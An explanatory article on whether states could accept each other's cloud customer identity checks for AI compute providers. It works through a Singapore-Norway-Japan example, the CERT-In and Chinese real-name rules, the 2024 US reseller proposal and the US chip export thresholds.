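# Mutual recognition of cloud customer verification between countries

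## What a cloud customer check is and what recognising one would mean

Mutual recognition of cloud customer verification is an arrangement, so far hypothetical, in which one state accepts an identity check that a cloud company carried out under another state's rules, so the customer doesn't have to repeat it. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) rent much of their computing power, sometimes in several countries, and some governments now require cloud companies to identify their customers. Each government writes its own rules, so a customer with contracts in three countries may have to prove its identity three times, to three standards. Banks, product testers and customs authorities faced versions of this problem long before cloud companies did.

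A *compute provider* is a company that rents out computing power, usually as a cloud service or from a data centre. A *customer check*, also called customer verification or know-your-customer, means identifying a customer and its owners and verifying what they say. Banks do a fuller version, *customer due diligence*, in which they also establish the purpose of the relationship and keep monitoring it. The *home state* is the state under whose rules and supervision a provider did the check. The *host state* is the one that would accept the result instead of requiring its own check.

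### What a provider learns from the bill, and what it has to ask

Developers train advanced AI models in data centres that hold tens of thousands of specialised chips. These data centres need a large upfront investment, and large operators can run them more cheaply than small ones. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers often rent data centre capacity for these reasons.

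Customers negotiate rentals on this scale. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that such orders cost tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team. The customer specifies the type and number of chips and how the provider should connect them, and the provider charges for each chip by the hour.

The provider can use those hours to calculate an upper limit on the customer's computing. If one chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a customer that rents 4,000 chips for thirty days (2,592,000 seconds) can perform at most 4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 operations, or about 10²⁵. The true figure will be lower, since no workload keeps every chip busy at full speed, but the order of magnitude is good enough for a legal threshold. Heim and colleagues think that providers could probably also tell from basic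 technical data whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. A provider could not tell what material the model was trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

None of this identifies anybody. A company that pays its invoices on time could have almost any owner.

Egan and Heim adapted their list of information for the customer check from banking. It includes the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, directors, senior managers, and a tax number or similar identifier. For key personnel and every beneficial owner, it adds full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and an official identity number. A *beneficial owner* is the person who ultimately owns or controls a corporate customer. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's test, which covers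 anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. The provider would then compare the answers with government registers at home and abroad.

Like a bank's due diligence, the list also goes beyond identity. The customer outlines what it wants the computing power for. If the customer is a *reseller*, a company that buys computing power and rents it to others, the provider looks into who the reseller's customers are. The provider then monitors usage totals for anything that no longer fits what the customer said, such as a contract extension far larger than the stated project needs, or what looks like training by a customer that said it would only run finished models.

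Purpose is the least reliable item on the list. Egan and Heim concede that a provider can collect a statement of purpose but will struggle to verify it, partly because some cloud services are designed to prevent the provider from looking at customers' data.

### A company from Singapore rents in Norway and then in Japan

For example, a company registered in Singapore that trains AI models might rent 4,000 chips from a Norwegian provider, which checks it under Norwegian rules. Six months later, the company wants to rent another 4,000 from a provider in Japan. This example assumes that Norway and Japan each require customer checks by law, and does not describe their present law. Norway is the home state and Japan is the host state. Singapore is neither, although both providers would consult its company register.

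The Japanese provider could reuse some of the Norwegian provider's findings. It would have to establish the rest itself, because those facts depend on the new contract, the current date or Japan's own rules.

| Fact | Could the Japanese provider take it over? |
|---|---|
| Legal name, form, registration number, registered office | Yes. These rarely change, and a fresh register extract confirms them |
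| Directors and beneficial owners | Yes, as they stood on the day of the Norwegian check |
| Identity documents of those people | Yes, if privacy law lets the Norwegian provider pass on the file or a certificate of it |
| Authority of the person who places the order | No. Someone else may be using the company's name |
| Purpose of the rental, and any resale | No. A new contract can have a new purpose |
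| Amount of computing power | No. Only the Japanese provider has the figures for its own chips |
| Presence on sanctions or export-control lists | No. Japan applies its own lists, as they stand on the day |

Ownership checks are the most valuable part of a customer check to recognise, and also the most difficult. Getting a register extract takes minutes, whereas tracing a chain of holding companies to a person can take much longer, so this is the work customers and providers would most like to avoid repeating. But the two states may define an owner differently. If Norway sets the threshold at 25 percent of shares and Japan sets it at 10 percent, an investor with 20 percent would be missing from the Norwegian provider's file, even though the provider had followed Norway's rules.

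The age of the file also matters. The Norwegian provider has a reason to keep it up to date while the company is its customer. Once the contract ends, the provider may stop updating it, in which case an investor who buys control of the company the following month will not appear in it.

Identity files can't reveal whether a customer has split a large project between countries. If Norway and Japan both required a report on any customer that used more than 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations on one project, a customer could use up to 10²⁵ operations over thirty days in Norway and the same again in Japan. The total could exceed the threshold without either provider's records showing it. Egan and Heim call this "structuring", after the bank customers who break up deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Developers prefer one tightly connected cluster of chips, which discourages splitting. But to detect it,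 providers would have to exchange usage figures, which is separate from accepting each other's identity checks. In the US case, Egan and Heim thought that competition law might restrict such exchanges.

Recognition would perhaps not save this customer much trouble. Egan and Heim expect a company of this kind to have its ownership papers ready because its bank has already asked for them, and a second file costs little compared with a contract worth tens of millions of dollars. The savings would add up faster under rules that covered every cloud customer, however small.

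### Accepting an identity and approving a customer

If Japan accepts the Norwegian check, it accepts that the company is who it claims to be and that certain people own it, but it does not agree to let the company rent anything. Heim and colleagues' scheme separates these functions. A provider *verifies* when it confirms who a customer is, and *enforces* when it restricts a customer's access. Egan and Heim likewise treat the check as a way to apply rules set elsewhere, such as the US government's Entity List. A verified company can still be on that list, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive certain US goods and technology.

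This separation makes recognition easier to consider, since a state that accepts foreign checks keeps control over whom it admits. In practice the two are harder to separate, because decisions about access depend on facts that a check under foreign rules may not have collected. For example, Egan and Heim suggest treating a board with significant ties to a "country of concern" as a warning sign. If Norway has no such category, or has a different list of countries, its provider will not have asked about those ties. The Japanese provider would then have a valid identity for the customer but would still need to ask the customer more questions.

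### Four arrangements that people tend to confuse

*Harmonisation* means making the rules the same. Norway and Japan would agree on one list of questions, one definition of a beneficial owner and one threshold. The Singapore company could prepare a single set of papers, but it would still have to give them to two providers, and each would check them. Identical rules would make it easier for the countries to agree to accept each other's checks, but they would still need to make that agreement.

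*Reliance* works between firms. Japanese law would let the Japanese provider use the Norwegian provider's file, but the Japanese provider would normally remain responsible for the result. If the file named the wrong owner, the Japanese regulator would pursue the Japanese provider, which might then have a contract claim against the Norwegian one. A cautious Japanese provider will therefore want to see the underlying documents, and may decide it is simpler to repeat the check.

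An *equivalence decision* is one state's finding that another's rules achieve the same result as its own. For example, Japan might study Norwegian law and supervision and declare that a Norwegian check satisfies Japanese requirements. Norway would not have to recognise Japanese checks in return, so a customer that started in Japan and moved to Norway might still face a second check. Japan could also withdraw the decision, and every provider that had built its procedures around it would then have to change them.

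*Mutual recognition* would commit Norway and Japan to accepting each other's checks even though their rules differ, so Japan would knowingly accept the gap left by the missing 20 percent investor. The company could move in either direction without repeating the recognised part of the check. Depending on the terms, the Japanese provider would meet its duty by accepting a valid Norwegian check, and the Norwegian provider and its supervisor would be responsible for a bad one. Japan would therefore have to trust Norwegian inspectors as well as Norwegian law, which is a lot to ask when few states have carried out any inspections in this field.

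### Which states require customer checks now

At least two large states, India and China, require cloud companies to identify their customers. Neither wrote its rule with AI training in mind.

India's customer check comes from CERT-In, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, which handles cyber incidents for the government. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) require data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private servers and virtual private networks to record seven items about each customer. These are a validated name; a validated address and contact numbers; the dates of hire; the IP addresses in use; the email address, IP address and time stamp from sign-up; the purpose of hiring the service; and the customer's "ownership pattern". Providers must keep the records for at least five years after the registration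 ends. Small customers are not exempt. CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) delayed the duty to validate names, addresses and contact numbers until 25 September 2022, about three months after the other duties took effect.

"Ownership pattern" covers the type of customer (individual, partnership, company and so on) and brief particulars of its key management, according to Khaitan & Co's *Decoding the new CERT In Directions*, a law firm's note on the government's later answers to common questions. This is narrower than beneficial ownership, so an Indian provider could comply without learning who ultimately owns the customer. The Directions also leave open how a provider should validate a name. Their annexed list of acceptable documents, which includes passports and driving licences, belongs to a paragraph on virtual-asset firms such as cryptocurrency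 exchanges.

Linklaters, another law firm, reports that, for cyber incidents, the same official answers extend the Directions to foreign companies that serve Indian customers. This matters for recognition because a provider in Norway with a customer in India could come under both Indian and Norwegian rules.

In China, the clearest rule is Article 21 of the National People's Congress' *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022), which explicitly mentions cloud services and server hosting. The provider must require real identity information when it signs the contract or confirms the service, and must refuse service to a user who does not supply it. Article 15 requires banks to identify beneficial owners and to keep checking customers for as long as they have them. Article 21 does not require cloud companies to do either, though Article 22 requires internet service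 providers to re-verify accounts they suspect of involvement in fraud.

China's more general Cybersecurity Law also has a real-identity rule, now Article 26. It covers network access, domain names, telephone services, information publication and instant messaging, but does not mention cloud services, according to a translation of the October 2025 text by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The amended law has taken effect, according to Zhang's notice for the Law Library of Congress, *China* (2026). More rules may follow from a draft cybercrime law that the Ministry of Public Security published on 31 January 2026, which includes duties to prevent cybercrime (CMS, *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment*, 2026). In mid-2026, NPC Observer's page tracking the bill, *Cybercrime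 Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China*, listed it as not yet enacted.

A requirement for one specific document can block a foreign check, as practice in China appears to show. Microsoft tells business customers of its Azure cloud in China, which the company 21Vianet operates, that real-name verification requires a State-registered business licence. This appears to mean a Chinese registration. If so, the Singapore company could not use its Norwegian file there, however thorough the file was.

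The United States proposed in 2024 that its cloud companies identify their foreign customers. Its export rule of November 2026 requires suppliers of advanced chips to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers have links to China or certain other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

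These rules would fit together badly. A file that met Egan and Heim's standard would more than satisfy India's ownership requirement, but an Indian file would lack the main information needed by a state that wanted to identify beneficial owners. India also requires sign-up data that only the new provider can generate.

### The 2023 proposal, and the absence of an agreement

When Egan and Heim published their proposal in 2023, US cloud companies did not have to verify their customers' identities before giving them access to advanced chips. A 2021 presidential order had told the Department of Commerce to create such a requirement for cloud infrastructure in general, to counter cyber attacks. Egan and Heim suggested building on it in two tiers, with a light check for all customers and the full set of checks for those whose total computing use exceeded a threshold. They proposed a threshold of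 about the amount of computing used to train the leading models of the day, which they expected to cover only a handful of models at first and more as training runs grew.

Egan and Heim did not think that the United States could do this alone for long. Customers who valued privacy, or had something to hide, would move to providers in countries with looser rules, and US companies would lose business without much gain in oversight. Egan and Heim therefore proposed that the United States work with partners on an aligned scheme, starting with countries that have many data centres, such as European countries and Japan. They wrote that the United States could eventually threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused, but they preferred to begin with diplomacy. A year later, Heim and colleagues again argued that success depends on adoption by many states.

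An intergovernmental body would come later, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments founded in 1989 and which sets standards against money laundering. The Task Force issues 40 recommendations that members put into their own law, and it publishes lists of countries whose safeguards fall short. A similar body for computing power would share information about risks and bring national standards closer together. In the terms used above, this is harmonisation with some pressure on countries to comply. The Norwegian and Japanese providers would ask the Singapore company the same questions, but this leaves open whether the second provider could accept answers that the first had already verified.

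There appears to be no agreement between countries to accept each other's cloud customer checks, although a clause in a wider trade or security agreement would be easy to miss. The Indian Directions make no provision for checks done abroad. The closest wording in Chinese law is a sentence in Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law. It provides for the state to promote mutual recognition among different electronic identity systems but does not mention foreign ones.

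## The 2024 US proposal: cloud companies answer for their foreign resellers

The Department of Commerce's proposed rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same, to the US standard. The Department published it on 29 January 2024 and appears never to have made it final. It still matters for mutual recognition because it deals in detail with customer checks done abroad by companies that may already have checked the same customers under their own country's law.

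Two presidential orders led to the proposal. President Trump's Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 told the Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting US servers and moving on before investigators could trace them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added that cloud companies would have to report foreign customers that trained certain large AI models, and would have to make their foreign resellers check identities. The Department worried that a foreign reseller might keep no record of its customers, leaving US investigators with nothing to obtain by legal process.

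### Which companies and customers the rule would cover

The rule applies to *infrastructure as a service* (IaaS), which means renting out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. The definition includes free trials, content delivery networks and proxy services, but not domain name registration. There is no minimum rental size, so a hobbyist abroad who rents one small server would need a check, just like a company that rents 4,000 AI chips.

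The rule covers any provider that is a "US person", meaning a US citizen or permanent resident, a company organised under US law, or anyone located in the United States. A service counts as American if a US person owns it or it operates on US territory. A US company's servers in Norway would therefore come under the rule even if every customer were Norwegian.

Foreign subsidiaries of US companies do not count as US providers. The Department made this explicit after commenters objected that including them would go beyond the 2021 order. The proposal could therefore cover one data centre near Oslo but not an identical one nearby, if the US parent owns and sells the service at the first and its Norwegian subsidiary does so at the second. However, a subsidiary that resold its parent's capacity would seem to fit the definition of a foreign reseller, and would then have to run the checks.

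The Department estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 US companies. The upper figure includes every US telecommunications reseller, most of which probably don't sell cloud services.

### The written identification programme

Each provider would have to write and follow a *customer identification program*, a document that sets out how it collects, verifies and stores customers' details. The provider would have to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer really is. This central test and the program's name come from US banking rules. Providers could adapt the program to their size, products and risks, as long as it met minimum requirements.

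The provider first has to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, the identity rules don't apply to the account. For everyone else, the provider must obtain at least:

- the name, including any other names under which a business trades
- the address, the place from which the customer will use the service and, for a company, the country or state whose law governs it
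- the names of the beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses that the customer uses to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each access

The list omits dates of birth, nationality and official identity numbers, all of which Egan and Heim had wanted for owners and key personnel. The Department left out national identity numbers because public comments had persuaded it that verifying them would be too burdensome and was unnecessary. Unlike Indian providers, the provider also does not have to ask what the customer wants the computing power for.

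The proposal counts as a beneficial owner anyone who has substantial control of the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it, a test that Egan and Heim had taken from the US Treasury. The Department did not define "substantial control" and asked the public what it should mean. Small differences in the wording of the percentage threshold also matter. If four founders each hold exactly 25 percent of a company, all four are beneficial owners under the US test. Under a foreign rule that counted only holdings of *more than* 25 percent, none of them would qualify through their shares alone, so a provider that followed that rule correctly could have no beneficial owners on file for the company.

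The provider can verify these details using documents, other methods such as database searches, or both, and should verify them before opening the account. The programme must also cover failed checks, including when to refuse a customer, when to close an account and on what restricted terms a customer may use the service in the meantime. Providers keep the records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it, compared with at least five years in India.

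### Reports on foreign customers that train large models

The identity file would normally stay with the provider. Information about large training runs would go to the US government.

A provider would have to report any transaction it knew of that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model useful for cyber attacks, for example one that could find software vulnerabilities. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that a transaction fits this description, so a provider could not avoid the duty by choosing not to look. The proposal sets no computing threshold. The Department planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as the technology changed.

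The report repeats the customer's identity details and adds the estimated number of operations in the training run, its expected start and end dates, and information on training practices and the chips involved. It also covers how the customer protects the *model weights* (the numbers a model learns in training) and any security incidents in the past four years that exposed them. The provider would have to get much of this from the customer, since its own records show little more than the amount of computing.

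The reporting requirement also covers some transactions other than ordinary rentals. In one of the Department's examples, a US company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own computing service. The US company must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a model of this kind.

### A Norwegian reseller and its Singaporean customer

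Suppose the Norwegian provider from the earlier example rents its chips from a US cloud company and resells the capacity to the AI developer from Singapore. As before, Norwegian law requires a customer check, and the provider has done one.

Before the US company could supply a new reseller, it would have to notify the Department that the reseller had an identification programme meeting the US requirements. The Norwegian company would therefore write a programme or extend its existing one to comply. It would collect any required information missing from its Norwegian file on the Singaporean developer, perhaps the payment source or IP address log, and apply the US ownership test.

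The Norwegian reseller would also have to run the US check on its Norwegian customers, because a "foreign" customer is anyone who is not a US person. A US company that rented from the reseller could be exempt once the reseller had established that the company and its owners were American.

The US company would file a certification form for each reseller every year. The form would describe how the reseller verifies identities, how it learns of changes in ownership, and what tools it uses to detect malicious activity and large training runs. It would also give the number of customers, the number of foreign accounts still unverified, and the date when each of those accounts will close if the check still fails. The US company would have to attest that the verification programme meets the US standard and that someone has reviewed it since the last certification.

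| Event | What must happen | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The Department requests the reseller's written programme | The US company hands it over | 10 calendar days |
| The reseller learns of a reportable training run | The reseller reports it to the US company | 15 calendar days |
| The US company receives that report | It files the report with the Department | 30 calendar days from the transaction |
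| The Department asks for more information about the run | The US company replies | 15 calendar days from the request |
| The US company knows that the reseller has not corrected a failure | It ends the relationship | 30 calendar days |

The last deadline is unclear because the proposed regulation and the Department's introduction to it differ. Under the regulation, the US company must start closing the reseller's account when it receives evidence that the reseller has no working programme or is not making good-faith efforts to prevent abuse. It must end the relationship within 30 days if it knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, or if continuing would otherwise increase the risk of malicious use. In the introduction, however, the Department says that the evidence alone requires termination within 30 days, and does not mention a chance to fix the problem.

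A reseller that fails to report training runs faces a milder consequence. The US company first asks the reseller to show that it complies or has corrected the problem. If the failure continues, the US company suspends the service and can resume it once the reseller gives adequate assurances.

The US company has good reason to be strict, because continuing to deal with a reseller that has no programme would itself be a violation. The civil penalty would be up to $250,000 (before inflation adjustments) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. If the US company will cut off the Oslo reseller for checking a customer inadequately, the Department does not need to send its own inspectors there.

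Norwegian authorities have no role in this arrangement. They don't certify the reseller, and a clean inspection by a Norwegian supervisor would not settle whether the programme satisfies the US rule. The arrangement resembles reliance because the US company uses a foreign firm's check, but that firm must follow US requirements and the US company is responsible for the result. The proposal therefore applies US rules in Norway through a supply contract, whereas recognition would mean accepting a check done under Norwegian rules.

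### The costs that the Department counted

The Department put the total cost to US companies at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. It did not estimate what foreign resellers would spend on their own programmes, because those costs would fall on foreign companies and because it did not know how many resellers there were. It did estimate the cost of the time US companies would spend explaining the rule to their foreign resellers, at $15,730 per company.

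The breakdown suggests where recognition might save money. The Department of Commerce assumed that each check takes about 20 minutes and costs $39 in staff time. A company with 100 new accounts a year would spend about $3,900 on checks and about $6,600 on updating and certifying its programme. With 1,000 new accounts and the Department's higher estimates for everything else, checks would cost about $39,000 a year, and updating and certifying the programme about $43,000.

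If foreign resellers have similar costs, accepting their individual checks would save them less than letting them keep a single programme for both countries. These assumptions are rough, and 20 minutes is surely too short for a customer owned through several holding companies.

### Where a foreign law could have counted

The proposed regulation gives no credit for complying with another country's customer-check law. The Department looked for federal rules that duplicate or conflict with the proposal, as US law requires when a rule may affect small businesses, and found none. That review doesn't extend to foreign law, so it would not have shown an overlap with Indian or Chinese rules.

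The proposal makes foreign checks easiest to reuse by letting resellers choose how to verify customers. A Norwegian reseller could use an extract from the Norwegian company register, or documents already collected for a Norwegian check. If its existing file contained everything on the US list and supported a reasonable belief about the customer's identity, the reseller would not need to start again. The Department also asked whether it should accept digital identification. These options could considerably reduce repeated work. But the Norwegian check would count only because its contents met the US test, and the reseller would have to fill any gaps.

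The rule is less strict for resellers inside the United States. A US reseller can adopt its supplier's identification programme instead of writing its own, if the supplier agrees, but it still has to identify its own customers.

The exemption looks more promising at first. The Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider, a particular foreign reseller, or a type of account or customer. To qualify, a company would set up an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program", which means written procedures for spotting warning signs of malicious activity and responding to them, for example by monitoring or closing an account. The Secretary would consult the heads of defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence, and would then weigh five factors:

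- whether the programme suits the size and nature of the business
- how well it can deter and detect abuse
- how well the company oversees its resellers
- how far it cooperates with law enforcement
- whether it takes part in joint industry work on detecting abuse

Foreign law is not among them. A reseller could perhaps cite good supervision in its home country as evidence that its procedures work, but the Secretary would still be judging the company, not the country's rules. Even if hundreds of resellers operated under the same Norwegian law, each would need its own finding, which the Secretary could revoke at any time.

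The executive orders allowed broader exemptions than the proposed regulation does. The 2021 order let the Secretary set the standards for exemptions and said these could include a finding that the company follows good security practice. The proposed regulation requires that finding. The Department could arguably have used the wider power to exempt all accounts whose holders had passed a check in a country with rules it trusted, which would in effect have been an equivalence decision. It asked the public which practices might serve as a "safe harbor", so a final rule could still have moved in this direction.

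Even then the exemption would have been poorly suited to recognition, because it rewards detecting attacks, which a company can do well without knowing who ultimately owns its customers. An exempt reseller would not have to meet the US identification requirements, so it might have no ownership records for anyone else to accept. If Japan agreed to recognise US customer checks, it would have to ask whether the provider had actually done one. An exempt reseller would still have to report large training runs, since the exemption does not cover that duty.

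A foreign government's cooperation matters in one part of the proposal, the section on "special measures". These would let the Secretary ban or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons, or for people in a whole country if enough of them used US cloud services for malicious activity. Before acting against a country, the Secretary must consider whether it has a legal assistance treaty with the United States and how well US officials have been able to obtain information there. A government's cooperation could therefore help its companies avoid a ban, but it would not shorten their customer checks.

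### Objections about foreign law, and the Department's answers

The Department had already collected 21 comments on an advance notice in September 2021. Some wanted any processing of customer data to comply with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Others asked the Department not to disrupt negotiations on data flows between the United States and other countries. But some complained that the GDPR had made it harder for US investigators to obtain data about the owners of internet domains.

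In reply, the Department of Commerce wrote that it had tried to keep the proposal consistent with national and international obligations, either because the law did not protect the information or because an exemption allowed its collection. It did not say which information or exemptions it meant. Names, home addresses and records of access are personal data in the ordinary sense, so a European reseller would have needed a more specific answer, particularly about sending a customer's details to the US government after a large training run. The reply also did not address duplicate checks, which can occur even when both checks are lawful.

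Some commenters warned that special measures would drive foreign customers to cloud companies based elsewhere. Egan and Heim later raised a similar concern about customer checks imposed by one country alone. As a partial safeguard, carried over from the 2021 order, the proposal would require the Secretary to consider whether a measure would put US providers at a significant competitive disadvantage before choosing it. The identification programme has no similar test. The Department's summary does not name the commenters, so it does not show whether any foreign government was among them.

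Industry groups objected to the proposal's breadth and design. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, argued that the definition of a cloud service was vague enough to include almost any online service that lets users enter information. It also argued that the Department had no substantial evidence that the rule would work.

The software association BSA asked for changes to the identification programme and the foreign reporting requirements, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Software group urges Commerce Dept. to scope foreign reporting requirements* (2024). In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off US cloud services but thought the proposed measures would not work.

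US agencies normally answer such comments when they publish a final rule. Without one, the 2024 objections have had no formal reply.

### A proposal without a final rule

The Department appears to have neither adopted nor withdrawn the proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, still listed it as proposed in May 2026. However, the archive had collected the text in March 2025 and warned that it might be out of date. The entry is weaker evidence than an official notice in the Federal Register, where a final rule or withdrawal would normally appear under the proposal's regulation number, 0694-AJ35.

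On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which contained the instruction to require reports on AI training and the most direct instruction to require reseller checks. He did not revoke his own 2021 order that day. That order covers the "sub-lessee" of a cloud service as well as the lessee, so the Department could perhaps use it to rebuild the reseller checks, but it would need another source of authority for the training reports.

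## US chip export rules: from approved operators to checks on customers' customers

The Department of Commerce can also reach foreign cloud companies through the chips they buy. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers US export rules, which still apply to the most advanced AI chips once they are abroad. A company may need a licence to ship these chips out of the United States, to send them from one foreign country to another (a *reexport*), or to pass them to a different user or use within a foreign country (a *transfer*). In January 2025 the Bureau planned to approve trusted data centre operators in advance, but it never enforced that plan. Since 19 November 2026 it has instead expected chip suppliers to find out whom a foreign data centre serves, using the data centre's own customer checks.

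### Approved operators under the AI Diffusion Rule

The 2025 plan was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, but relaxed this requirement for destinations the United States trusted. Eighteen allies and partners, including Norway, Japan and Taiwan, could receive the chips without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The Bureau would normally grant licences for many other countries until exports reached a national cap, and would normally refuse them for the most sensitive countries.

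The list of allies resembled an equivalence decision, since the United States alone drew it up and could change it. But the list involved no assessment of anyone's customer checks. Nothing suggests that a country needed a law on cloud customer checks to be listed, and the United States had no such law.

Operators could also apply to become *validated end users*, which let suppliers send them chips without a separate licence each time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had created this status for data centres, and the AI Diffusion Rule split it in two. A *universal* approval would let a company from the United States or certain allied countries build data centres almost anywhere, if it kept at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. A *national* approval was open to companies from any country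 not under a US arms embargo, but covered only specified locations and a set amount of computing power.

CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US trade regulations, still carried the criteria for approval in August 2026. An operator had to show that it:

- met security standards for buildings, networks and staff at large data centres, or had a credible plan to do so
- complied with US export law, or had a credible plan to do so
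- respected human rights, or had a credible plan to do so
- had no ties to the military or military-intelligence users named in US export rules, a test that also covered its parent companies, subsidiaries and their staff

Applicants also had to disclose business dealings with governments and militaries in the embargoed countries, according to the US government notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*. The Bureau would then publish the names of operators with national approval so suppliers would know they could ship to them.

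This recognition was one-sided and applied to companies. The Bureau set the criteria and decided which companies met them. A Malaysian operator could not qualify by showing that Malaysian inspectors had found its customer checks satisfactory, although that finding might have supported its application.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also gave cloud companies a reason to treat customers differently by country. It added a warning sign for companies that provided computing services to help train a model with export-controlled weights, if the customer or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the listed allied countries. The Singaporean developer from the earlier example would have triggered it. A Japanese developer with the same owners' names, documents and project would not have, provided its parent was also headquartered in a listed country.

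### How an operator could lose its approval

The Bureau can withdraw this kind of approval, as it did for foreign-owned chip factories in China. Several foreign companies with factories there had validated end-user status, which let them import most US equipment and technology without individual licences. In August 2025 the Bureau ended that status for all of them and gave them 120 days to apply for licences. It said it would grant licences for existing operations but not for expansion or better technology.

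The announcement, collected in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), called the status a loophole and objected that US-owned factories did not have it. It did not accuse any of these companies of breaking a condition. An approved data centre operator could similarly keep good records and still lose its approval if US policy changed.

The Bureau dropped the data centre approvals along with the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, but that month the Bureau announced that it would rescind it. The scheme therefore offers little evidence on whether approved operators would have kept out the customers that worried the United States. The Department reportedly withdrew a draft replacement in March 2026, and it is unclear whether that draft sought assurances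 from other governments.

### When a foreign data centre needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and replaced it with a narrower control. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately while the Bureau collected public comments. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following a presidential order.

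The new rule responds to a gap in the older controls, under which companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the best US chips but appeared to be able to rent them in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP) to or for restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The Bureau decides applications case by case.

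TPP measures the computing power of a chip. The formula takes the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps in trillions a second, doubles it because each step contains a multiplication and an addition, and multiplies the result by the length of the numbers in bits. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

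12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96 chips

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold with its 758th H100. The Bureau did not publish a hardware equivalent for the threshold, but an article in the National Law Review (2026) calculates one for several products.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
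| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack of 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each recipient import 26,900,000 TPP of chips (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. The new threshold is less than half of that, and it applies to the computing power a data centre provides to restricted companies, not to the chips it imports. A data centre with 100,000 chips could stay below the threshold if it served only a few small customers from China.

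If the Singaporean developer rented 4,000 H100s in Norway, it would have about 63 million TPP, more than five times the threshold. The rental would require the Norwegian provider's supplier to get a licence only if the developer had a parent company in a restricted country or was working for a company from one.

The threshold measures capacity and doesn't appear to limit how long a customer can use it. At the 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip assumed earlier, 757 H100s could perform at most about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, more than twice what 4,000 chips could do in thirty days. A patient customer could therefore train a fairly large model without crossing the threshold.

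### Splitting the computing between sites

Data centres count together if they are "linked", meaning that physical or digital connections let them work as one pool of computing power. Two linked sites that each provide 400 H100s to a Chinese company would together provide 12.7 million TPP and cross the threshold. If two unconnected providers in Norway and Japan each rented 400 chips to the same company, each would probably stay below the threshold, and customer checks alone would not reveal this "structuring".

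It is also unclear whether computing provided to different customers at one site should be added together. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the threshold as computing provided to companies from restricted countries, in the plural. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as computing provided to a single company, and advises data centres to keep a total for each customer group. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 100 H100s, the data centre would exceed the threshold on the first reading but not on the second.

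Small data centres may have a separate problem with a 2023 control that requires a licence for advanced chips supplied "for" a company from a restricted country. The Bureau now says that this has always included chips abroad if such a company bought them, or was the sole or main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the data centre's computing power. A Chinese company renting 250 of a site's 400 H100s would be below the new threshold of 4 million TPP, but the older control would apply because the company would be using 62.5 percent of the site's computing power.

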